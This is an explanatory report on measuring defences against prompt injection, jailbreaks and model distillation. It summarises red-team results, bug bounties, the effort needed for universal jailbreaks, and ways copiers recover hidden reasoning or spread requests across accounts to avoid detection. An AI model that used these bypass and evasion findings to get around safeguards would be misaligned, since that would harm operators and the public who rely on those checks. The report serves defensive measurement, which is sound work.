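| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's 15-try rate more than doubles between Anthropic's July card and its September card. Between the two, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 and 1,804. In September, Gray Swan also tested the newest Claude models with a feature that passes some requests to an older model when a classifier detects a sensitive subject. Fable 5.1's rate is about a fifth of Opus 5's on the September benchmark, but about half of Opus 5's July rate, which was measured on the smaller benchmark.

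Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose which results to publish and had an obvious interest in them. In the September card, the most robust model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their protections against prompt injection, while the other models ran on public services that may have had such protections. This would tend to favour the other models, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. None of these figures measures how often an ordinary malicious web page succeeds, because each try used an attack that had already worked elsewhere.

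For coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 tries at each of the same 40 scenarios with the new model. The results for Opus 5 show how far one model's rate can move:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful tries | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful tries with an injection filter |
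|---|---|---|---|
| July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| September card, same attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |
| September card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |

Even in July, when the success rate per try was only 0.56%, an attacker who kept trying could succeed in about a third of the scenarios. The rise to 2.68% probably comes from the older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response in September. The jump to 91% comes from a better attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive, since real attackers can't usually practise on the exact system they will face, and repeated tries make them easier to detect. The 91% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But the July attacker had the same advantage and its success rate was still more than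 100 times lower, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

(All of these runs used extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Gray Swan discovered that it had mislabelled some runs in earlier cards as "without thinking".)

The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of its tries against Fable 5.1. A classifier sent about 64% of the traffic to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every success came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests came from only 40 scenarios and, because the classifier had already diverted the other traffic, weren't a random sample of attacks. They therefore don't justify an upper limit of about 0.1% (3 divided by 2,826) on the success rate against Fable 5.1 alone. Customers use the two models together, so the 57% rate is the one that applies to them.

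Rates also vary with what the agent is operating. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February system card. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%. The two 200-try rates match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic's later cards use for this test. If the February test also used 14, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% rate runs from about 49% to 95%.

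Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar spread. VentureBeat reported that 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded in coding environments, and Anthropic's July card lists 31.5% for browsers. But professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, so the difference may be due to the attackers as much as to the browser.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran the browser test in 110 environments with ten tries in each, and a program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 tries succeeded, across ten environments. The success rate doesn't measure severity, but Anthropic says it checked the successful attacks by hand and that all were in low-severity scenarios. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If we count environments rather than tries, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 ÷ 110, or about 2.7%. That limit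 applies to attacks red-teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, not to attacks designed to get past the new safeguards.

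## Measuring how much effort a bypass takes

As the tests of Claude Opus 5 showed, a success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the safeguards, so an operator can't tell from it how hard the safeguards are to beat. To judge that, testers have to measure the hours, requests, money and skill needed to find a bypass.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed set of published attacks. These tests usually overstate protection, because the attacks are older than the defence and its developer may have trained it on similar ones. Real attackers notice what a defence blocks and try something else. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence and revises in response to it.

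Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran an online competition with more than 500 people. Attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against a defence called Spotlighting, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The most robust of four stand-alone filters let through 71% of attacks.

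These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't measure effort, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was, and so assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Two defences could both end up at 95% even if one took an afternoon to break and the other took a month. The defences also have different drawbacks for the operator. The filters wrongly flagged harmless material more often than the other defences, while a defence called MELON runs the model twice.

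Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also credit a defence with refusals the model would have made anyway. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences on six downloadable models, using 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts without adapting them. With no defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, and the other two complied with 24 and 56, for an average attack success rate of 13.3%. With five of the defences, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%. Anyone who tested those five only on Qwen 3.6, one of the four resistant models, would have measured a success rate of 0% every time, the same as with no defence. Testers should always run the same attacks with the defence switched off.

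In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the jailbreaks worked more often than with no defence. The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, with a defence called SmoothLLM. Across 30 comparisons of 100 prompts each, one increase of that size could be luck. On average, though, SmoothLLM didn't make the jailbreaks work less often, and it needs roughly ten times the computation because it answers ten altered copies of every request. Its developers had reported that the type of attack they designed it to stop succeeded less than 1% of the time. Pratap and colleagues mostly didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so the full drawbacks of these defences are unknown.

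(They tested the sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, with a different set of attacks. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful ones.)

### What to record

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Expert hours | Working time of the whole team, from getting access to the first bypass that a reviewer confirms, including time spent on reading and building tools |
| Requests | Everything the team sends to the system in that time |
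| Money | Wages, computing and accounts |
| Skill and information | The testers' experience, and what the operator told them about the safeguards |
| Breadth | Share of a set of forbidden requests for which the same method works |
| Quality | How good the answers are compared with those of the same model without safeguards |
| Survival time | Time from the first success to a fix that a retest confirms |

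A bypass that takes less of a tester's time can take more requests. Suppose one tester breaks Wren by hand in 40 hours with 800 requests, and another uses automated tools that need only two hours of attention but send 50,000 requests. The automated attack is much easier to notice, so an operator that quickly bans suspicious accounts might stop it before it succeeds. If the test exempts the testers' accounts from bans, the operator can use the number of requests to help judge whether bans would have made a difference.

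The range of requests a bypass works on matters because a dangerous project usually involves many questions. Most research on effort measures the time it takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a subject. Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as universal, so a reported number of hours is hard to interpret without the definition.

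Quality matters because some bypasses make the model's answers worse. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that lowered its score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would struggle to use a model that is wrong half the time, but the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

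### Testers who never succeed

Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Wren. Four succeed, after 6, 14, 22 and 35 hours. Two give up after 10 and 20 hours, and the other four use all 40 hours and find nothing. The average for the four who succeeded is about 19 hours, but this leaves out the 190 hours spent by the six who didn't. The average can also fall when safeguards improve. If better safeguards had also stopped the two slower successful testers, it would have dropped to 10 hours.

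If a tester fails to bypass a control, the time they spent is only a lower bound on the time a bypass would take them. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. Recording it as an ordinary time would count the failed attempt as a success.

The usual way to include these lower bounds is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each success, the analyst calculates the share of the testers still working who didn't succeed at that moment, and multiplies the shares together:

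| Time of success | Testers still working | Share who didn't succeed then | Estimated share with no jailbreak yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 14 hours | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 22 hours | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 35 hours | 5 | 4/5 | 53% |

So about 47% of such testers would find a jailbreak within 40 hours, which means the median time is more than 40 hours. Counting four successes out of ten gives 40%, which is too low because two testers left before using all their time. The 47% estimate assumes that those two would have done about as well as the testers who carried on. If they left because they had run out of ideas, 47% is too high.

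A cruder method divides everyone's hours by the number of successes. The ten testers worked 267 hours and produced four jailbreaks, or about 67 hours per jailbreak. This assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to produce a jailbreak. With only four successes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 26 to 245 hours. If nobody had succeeded in those 267 hours, the rule of dividing by 3 would also apply, and the testers could say with 95% confidence that a jailbreak takes at least 89 hours on average.

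### Anthropic's bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Anthropic has used several to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

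None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a participant survey that people spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They caution that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reports. Dividing by 3 gives at least about 1,570 hours per universal jailbreak, or about 1,080 if the true total was at the bottom of the interval.

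That result depends heavily on the definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and by that standard participants would have succeeded about once every 520 hours. The grading was also imperfect. In the most successful reports, participants had mostly found ways to score points without getting much useful information, so some of the nine were probably less dangerous than their scores suggest. One other report seemed to answer every question, but a software error had let through some text that the filter had flagged. An operator should exclude such a case when evaluating the filter and include it when evaluating the whole system, since a real attacker could have exploited the error.

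The system that bounty participants attacked for thousands of hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable commercially. The paper's better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, belong to a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version stopped more than 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, but the bounty participants never attacked it. Quoting the thousands of hours together with the 0.38% therefore combines results from two different systems.

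Cunningham and colleagues come closer to measuring protection and cost on the same systems. They compare four versions of the filters that people attacked in later bounties. A method counts as a success if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions, in at least half the detail. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Successes | Testers' requests | Successes per million requests (95% interval) | Share of live traffic refused | Computation, relative to the earlier design |
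|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The filters needed much less computation, and even the highest refusal rate is low. At Wren's 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals, some of them justified. Cunningham and colleagues publish no figure for delay. An operator can measure it as the extra time before the first words appear, for the typical request and for the slowest 5%.

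The gain in protection is much less certain. If the production version were no harder to break than the earlier design, there would still be about a 15% chance of a split at least as favourable as 13 successes to one. Anthropic also changed the bounties for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking guides, and moving the rewards towards methods that answer more questions.

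The production version also shows why reporting only a successful tester's time is misleading. Its one success took the finder 30 hours, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version in total. The finder may have been talented or lucky, so the total is a better guide to how much testing the operator would have to pay for to get another success. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the 30 hours is longer than the quickest success against any other version, but this comparison is weak because the quickest of 13 successes will tend to be quicker than a single one.

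Nobody in the bounty found a method that got either of the last two versions to answer all eight questions. However, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that nobody wins shows that the participants didn't succeed on the terms offered, but better-equipped people still might.

### Expert time and the cost of an attack

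The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own experts to measure this effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse to work on the older system, and more than seven hours on the newer one. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

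The 40-fold difference is progress for that system, but not for AI systems in general. AISI found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's testing team, says a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An operator should therefore measure effort separately for each kind of misuse. It should also repeat the measurement for each new model, since AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

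AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. According to The Decoder, AISI later spent six hours developing one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. That time can't be compared with the seven hours above, because the two jailbreaks covered different subjects.

Effort can also be expressed as a price. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models under identical conditions with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, all built from publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subjects. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal attack at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini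 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost for those models "above $14,200".

That last figure is another lower bound, and it is weaker than it sounds. If the search cost $14,200 and each dollar was equally likely to lead to a success, the search would still fail 37% of the time against a model with an average cost of $14,200 per success. At 95% confidence, the average cost is above about $4,700, which is still about 80 times the cost for Grok. The announcement gives no refusal rates for harmless requests, so the two models that were not bypassed may also refuse more legitimate users.

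FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, and stronger testers got further. Penligent, a security company's blog, reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those specific attacks before release. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used weaker attacks and tested the model after those fixes, but an operator that saw only one result would get a poor idea of how safe the model is.

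### How long a bypass survives

A bypass that takes seven hours to find is worth much more to an attacker if it then works for a year. The retest that confirms a fix should include close variants. If Wren's operator blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak after two days, but a reworded version works for another month, the wording survived two days and the method about a month. (A fixed set of attacks is the right tool here, because the operator wants to know whether old attacks still work.)

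Fixes are hard to confirm from outside the company. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI shares its findings with companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. Until somebody can test that version, there is also only a lower bound on how long the jailbreak kept working. If a model's weights are public, the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

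Effort and survival time together determine how much of the time attackers have a working bypass. If they start looking for a new one only when the old one stops working:

share of time exposed = survival time ÷ (survival time + time to find the next bypass)

Suppose a bypass of Wren survives for 10 days and attackers then need five days to find another. Wren is exposed for 10 days in every 15, or 67% of the time. Either doubling the attackers' search time to 10 days or halving the survival time to five days would reduce this to 50%. Faster repairs may be cheaper than stronger filters for an operator in this position. If attackers kept a spare bypass ready, exposure would be higher than the formula predicts.

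### Whether effort depends on the testers

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these measures depend on the testers as much as on the safeguards. Experts broke a system that bounty participants had failed to break completely. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selection of their tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Pay probably matters too. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and a criminal group or a government could offer far more.

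Testers can't remove this dependence, but they can stop it from distorting comparisons. They should state the budget, the instructions and the team's experience in advance, and have several teams test each version. Suppose three teams look for a universal jailbreak in two versions of Wren, with up to 60 hours for each:

| Team | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 20 hours |
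| B | 9 hours | 31 hours |
| C | 15 hours | More than 60 hours |

On the old version, the slowest team took almost four times as long as the fastest. But every team needed at least three times as long on the new version, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. If the operator had hired only team C for the old version and only team A for the new one, the time would have risen from 15 hours to just 20. With the teams swapped, it would have risen from four hours to more than 60. All three teams had already practised on the old version when they tested the new one, so the true improvement may be larger.

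AISI's 40-fold difference comes from one pair of tests, so it could be partly due to chance or to who did the testing. FAR.AI's comparison is stronger here because all four models faced the same attacks. Neither comparison can predict how long a particular criminal would need. Repeating a test with several teams can show that one version is harder to break than another for people like the testers, but the operator still has to judge whether its likely attackers have more skill, more money or better information than the testers.

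The comparison also goes out of date as attackers improve. An operator can check for this by keeping an old version and having each new team attack it. If the teams of 2027 break the old version in one hour instead of nine, attacks have become easier, and the times the operator measured for its current safeguards in 2026 probably also overstate how long a bypass would take now.

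## Measuring extraction of a model's capabilities

A company that wants to copy a model's abilities can collect millions of answers without asking for anything forbidden, so tests of how well the model refuses requests don't measure how much the company took. To measure this loss, an operator has to work out which requests were part of the same effort, how much text the company collected and whether that text improved another model.

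### How answers become a copy

In distillation, one model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and a developer trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes capability extraction when someone does it to another company's model without permission. The copier never obtains the teacher's weights, so LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that "theft" is an inaccurate word for it.

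Copiers particularly want *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. A student model trained on these steps can learn to imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. The large developers therefore hide the steps and show customers at most a summary.

A single request in a campaign to extract a model's capabilities usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The right unit to count is therefore the campaign, because the evidence is in the pattern across requests.

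Operators also need to say what counts as a campaign. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale extraction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model. If a start-up openly collected 5,000 answers against the terms of service, that could count under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

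### What to measure in a campaign

Suppose a rival opens 400 accounts on Wren on 1 March. Each account sends 50 coding questions a day and gets answers of about 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The average Wren account sends 20 requests a day, so 50 doesn't stand out, and the campaign makes up only 0.2% of Wren's traffic. On 21 March an analyst notices that the accounts share payment cards and wording, and staff ban them all on 23 March.

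| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for this campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Accounts, requests and output tokens that the linking rule assigns to the campaign | 400 accounts, 20,000 requests and 40 million tokens a day |
| Time to detect | First request to discovery | 20 days |
| Volume taken before disruption | Everything the accounts received between the first request and the ban | 440,000 answers, or 880 million tokens |
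| Return after a ban | Requests from linked new accounts in the 22 days after the ban ÷ requests in the 22 days before it | 330,000 ÷ 440,000 = 75% |
| Gain in the copying model | The student's score after training on the answers − its score without them | Unknown, but the operator can estimate it |

The number of tokens is often a better guide to the loss than the number of requests. A copier who gets 20,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each has taken 200 million tokens. One who gets 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each has taken 50 million, with five times as many requests.

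The rate at which banned users return shows whether bans achieve anything. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it links to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A measured return rate is a minimum, because staff can count only the new accounts they link to old ones. A rate of 0% might mean that the copiers gave up, came back undetected with new cards and different wording, or went elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, because its staff thought the safeguards on those were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked in that case, but a measure that covered only Fable would miss the rest of the campaign.

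Some copying involves no suspicious requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The requests came from ordinary users of third-party services, which logged the conversations and sold them. An operator that counted only SenseTime's own requests would miss these transcripts, however good its monitoring was.

### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

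Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published figures in 2026. Google's come from a February threat report, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* summarises them. OpenAI's come from its September post, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers in detail. The averages in the table are calculated from the published totals.

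| Disclosure | What the developer counted | Accounts or users | Period | Average per account | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | Not given | About 670 | Success rate, tokens, dates |
| Google, February, as Computer Weekly reports it | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Success rate, accounts, dates |
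| Anthropic, September: Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 on the busiest day | May to July | Up to about 850 on that day | Success rate, total accounts |
| Anthropic, September: one Moonshot episode | Almost 300,000 relayed requests | 5,380 | Ten days | About 56 | How many answers Moonshot kept for training |
| OpenAI, September, as Tom's Hardware reports it | 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern | Over 4,000 | Two days | About 4 | Success rate, models targeted, users linked to Moonshot |

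The numbers in the second column are not a sound basis for ranking these campaigns. Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which includes an answer. OpenAI counts requests meant to obtain hidden reasoning, whether or not they worked, and leaves out any ordinary answers that the same people collected. The Moonshot episode is also a small part of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to that company between May and July.

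February's total is also unevenly split. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, so the average of 670 per account is not a reliable estimate for DeepSeek.

The most important omission is the success rate. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI described the 16,000 requests as not necessarily successful but didn't say how many worked. The operators would have obtained 160 reasoning traces at a 1% success rate and 14,400 at 90%. In the research described below, 10,000 questions were enough to improve a small model measurably, so the success rate could determine whether the campaign was worth the effort.

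Even a known success rate can mislead if the attempts were a trial run. Anthropic reports that one company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Suppose 12 of 12,000 techniques worked, and the company then sent 100,000 requests using only those 12. If half of these requests succeeded, the company would have 50,000 reasoning traces, despite the trial's 99.9% block rate. Operators should therefore report the number of successful extractions alongside the rate, and report trials separately from the campaigns that follow.

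None of these disclosures includes enough dates to calculate a time to detect. OpenAI's comes closest, with activity that began at low volume on 1 July, rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. The activity lasted about 27 days, but OpenAI may have discovered the early requests only when it looked back through its logs after the surge.

A larger figure from the same campaign is similarly uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts when it investigated further. The campaign nearly quadrupled in a few days by Johnson's account, but it may have been that large all along by Business Today's. A developer can prevent this confusion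 by publishing the dates of both the activity and its discovery with each count.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also changed. In June it reported 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September it reported 151 million between May and July. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day in the earlier period and 1.6 million in the later one. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more of the traffic to Alibaba. The September report doesn't reconcile the two counts, so we can't use the increase to measure how fast distillation is growing.

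### Usage signals and heavy ordinary use

In September 2026 three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, published advice on detecting these campaigns. The summary of NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names three usage signals without giving formulas. An operator could define them like this:

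| Signal | Possible measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription-to-usage ratio | An account's tokens ÷ the median for accounts on the same plan | A programmer who leaves an agent running all day |
| Immediate maximum usage from new accounts | Share of new accounts that reach their limit within 24 hours | A company that has just switched from a competitor |
| Enterprise-scale throughput | Requests per minute sustained over several hours on a personal plan | A small business that bought the wrong plan |

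The first signal is meant partly to detect companies that, according to the agencies, buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

All three signals detect heavy use of an account. On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign averaged up to about 850 exchanges per account, which would probably stand out. The Moonshot accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, and the users in OpenAI's case made about four in two days. A few accounts may have been much busier than these averages, but most of the accounts in those two cases, and all 400 in the Wren example, would presumably have triggered none of the three signals.

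Copiers can lower their use per account by opening more accounts, and commercial proxy services do this for them. These services, which the agencies say are also known as "transfer stations", resell access to models in places where the developers don't offer it. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts are used through stolen keys, so they also carry the real owners' legitimate requests.

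The content of the requests may not help either. Anthropic says that in the ten-day episode Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Because customers wrote these questions, they wouldn't have had the repetitive structure that Anthropic described in February as typical of distillation.

Copiers are also rare among customers, so most accounts these signals flag will be innocent. Links between accounts can help separate copiers from other customers. Suppose 2,000 new Wren accounts reach their limit on their first day, and 200 of them belong to copiers. Staff narrow the list to accounts that share both wording and payment details with at least 20 others. This leaves 150 accounts, of which 120 belong to copiers and 30 to employees of one company whose coding tool adds the same instructions to every request. Precision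 rises from 10% to 80%, but the check misses 80 of the 200 copiers' accounts.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. An operator that follows this advice needs another paired measure, the share of harmless accounts that receive altered answers. Innocent customers will complain about a suspended account but may never notice slightly worse answers. Copiers may well notice, since the agencies report that some test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

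An operator can run imitation campaigns to find out how few requests per account a campaign must send to escape notice. Suppose Wren's testers run three campaigns, each sending 20,000 requests a day, spread over 40, 400 and 4,000 accounts respectively. The monitoring finds the first after one day and the second after nine, but still hasn't found the third after 60. The campaigns therefore make 20,000, 180,000 and at least 1.2 million requests before they are detected. These figures are much more informative than a single detection rate because they show how much a copier gains by spreading requests over more accounts.

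### Whether the copy works

The usual measure of how closely a copy resembles the original is *agreement* (also called fidelity), the share of test questions on which both models give the same answer. Agreement needs a baseline for comparison, because accurate models often give the same answers even when neither is a copy of the other. Two models that each answer 80% of the questions on the same test correctly must agree on at least 60% of the questions.

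Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose a model called Wren gets 200 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and a suspected copy picks the same wrong answer on 110 of those. If unrelated models of similar ability match Wren's wrong answer on only 40 to 60, similar ability alone doesn't explain the overlap. This still doesn't prove copying, because both developers could have trained on the same faulty textbook.

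Agreement doesn't show how much the copier benefited. For that, the operator can copy its own model as an experiment. In this invented example, Wren's staff train a small student on 100,000 answers from different sources and then test it on new coding tasks:

| What the student trained on | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40% |
| Answers from a model that anyone can download | 52% |
| Wren's answers with full reasoning | 58% |
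| Wren's answers with a short summary of the reasoning | 55% |

Training on Wren's full reasoning raises the student's score by 18 points, but the student could gain 12 of those without copying Wren. Copying Wren therefore adds six points, or three if the student trains on summaries of the reasoning instead. Staff could also repeat the experiment with 10,000 answers and then a million to learn how quickly they need to detect a campaign. If most of the gain comes from the first 50,000 answers, catching a copier after 440,000 is too late to prevent much of it.

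Anthropic says its own research of this kind found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the disclosed campaigns collected. Its September report includes no scores or volumes for these experiments, so outsiders can't judge how large the gains were.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes training a model to write plausible reasoning from only a question, the target model's answer and, optionally, the target's reasoning summary. Where the real traces were available for comparison, the reconstructed ones overlapped with them closely. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the first paper's results, in which the target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and the student was a small, older model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The student scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after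 training on answers to 10,000 questions, and 76.0% when the training data also included the reconstructed reasoning.

The 7.6-point improvement is only the part of the gain from copying that came from the reasoning. If each score comes from one pass through the test's 500 problems, the 95% interval for the improvement is roughly 2 to 13 points. A much larger student might gain more or less. Still, the student in this experiment improved even though none of the hidden reasoning leaked, which is a serious problem for anyone who measures protection by whether that reasoning stays hidden.

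Panfilov and colleagues found a weakness that let customers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI recover reasoning that those companies meant to hide. They didn't have the original reasoning to compare it with, so they checked whether the recovered text was about as long as the reasoning the provider had charged for. The lengths were close for most problems, which is good evidence that little was missing, though some of the recovered words could still be wrong.

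The researchers also found that a copier could extract a strong model's reasoning through a cheaper model from the same company. Monitoring only the strongest model could therefore miss the extraction. The providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards.

Cost is another measure of success, and it depends on what the copier obtains. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small fraction of a model and not enough to run a copy, so these prices are mainly of historical interest. Panfilov and colleagues put the cost of recovering 10,000 hidden traces at about $720, excluding the cost of producing the original reasoning. A complete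 estimate for a campaign would add the costs of accounts, failed requests, cleaning the text and training the student model.

### Who ran the campaign

An accusation of distillation combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The accounts acted together.** Shared payment cards, synchronised timing and similar wording support this.
- **A particular company controlled them.** Network addresses and details in the requests may identify its staff.
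- **The company trained a model on what it collected.** Its training records would settle the matter, but outsiders rarely see them.

In February, Anthropic described its evidence in general terms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic added that Zhipu had used Claude to clean up reasoning traces for training, and counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days. This is fairly strong evidence of purpose, because a customer with an ordinary use for Claude would have little reason to clean up reasoning traces for training. But only Anthropic has the logs, so nobody else can check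 the attribution.

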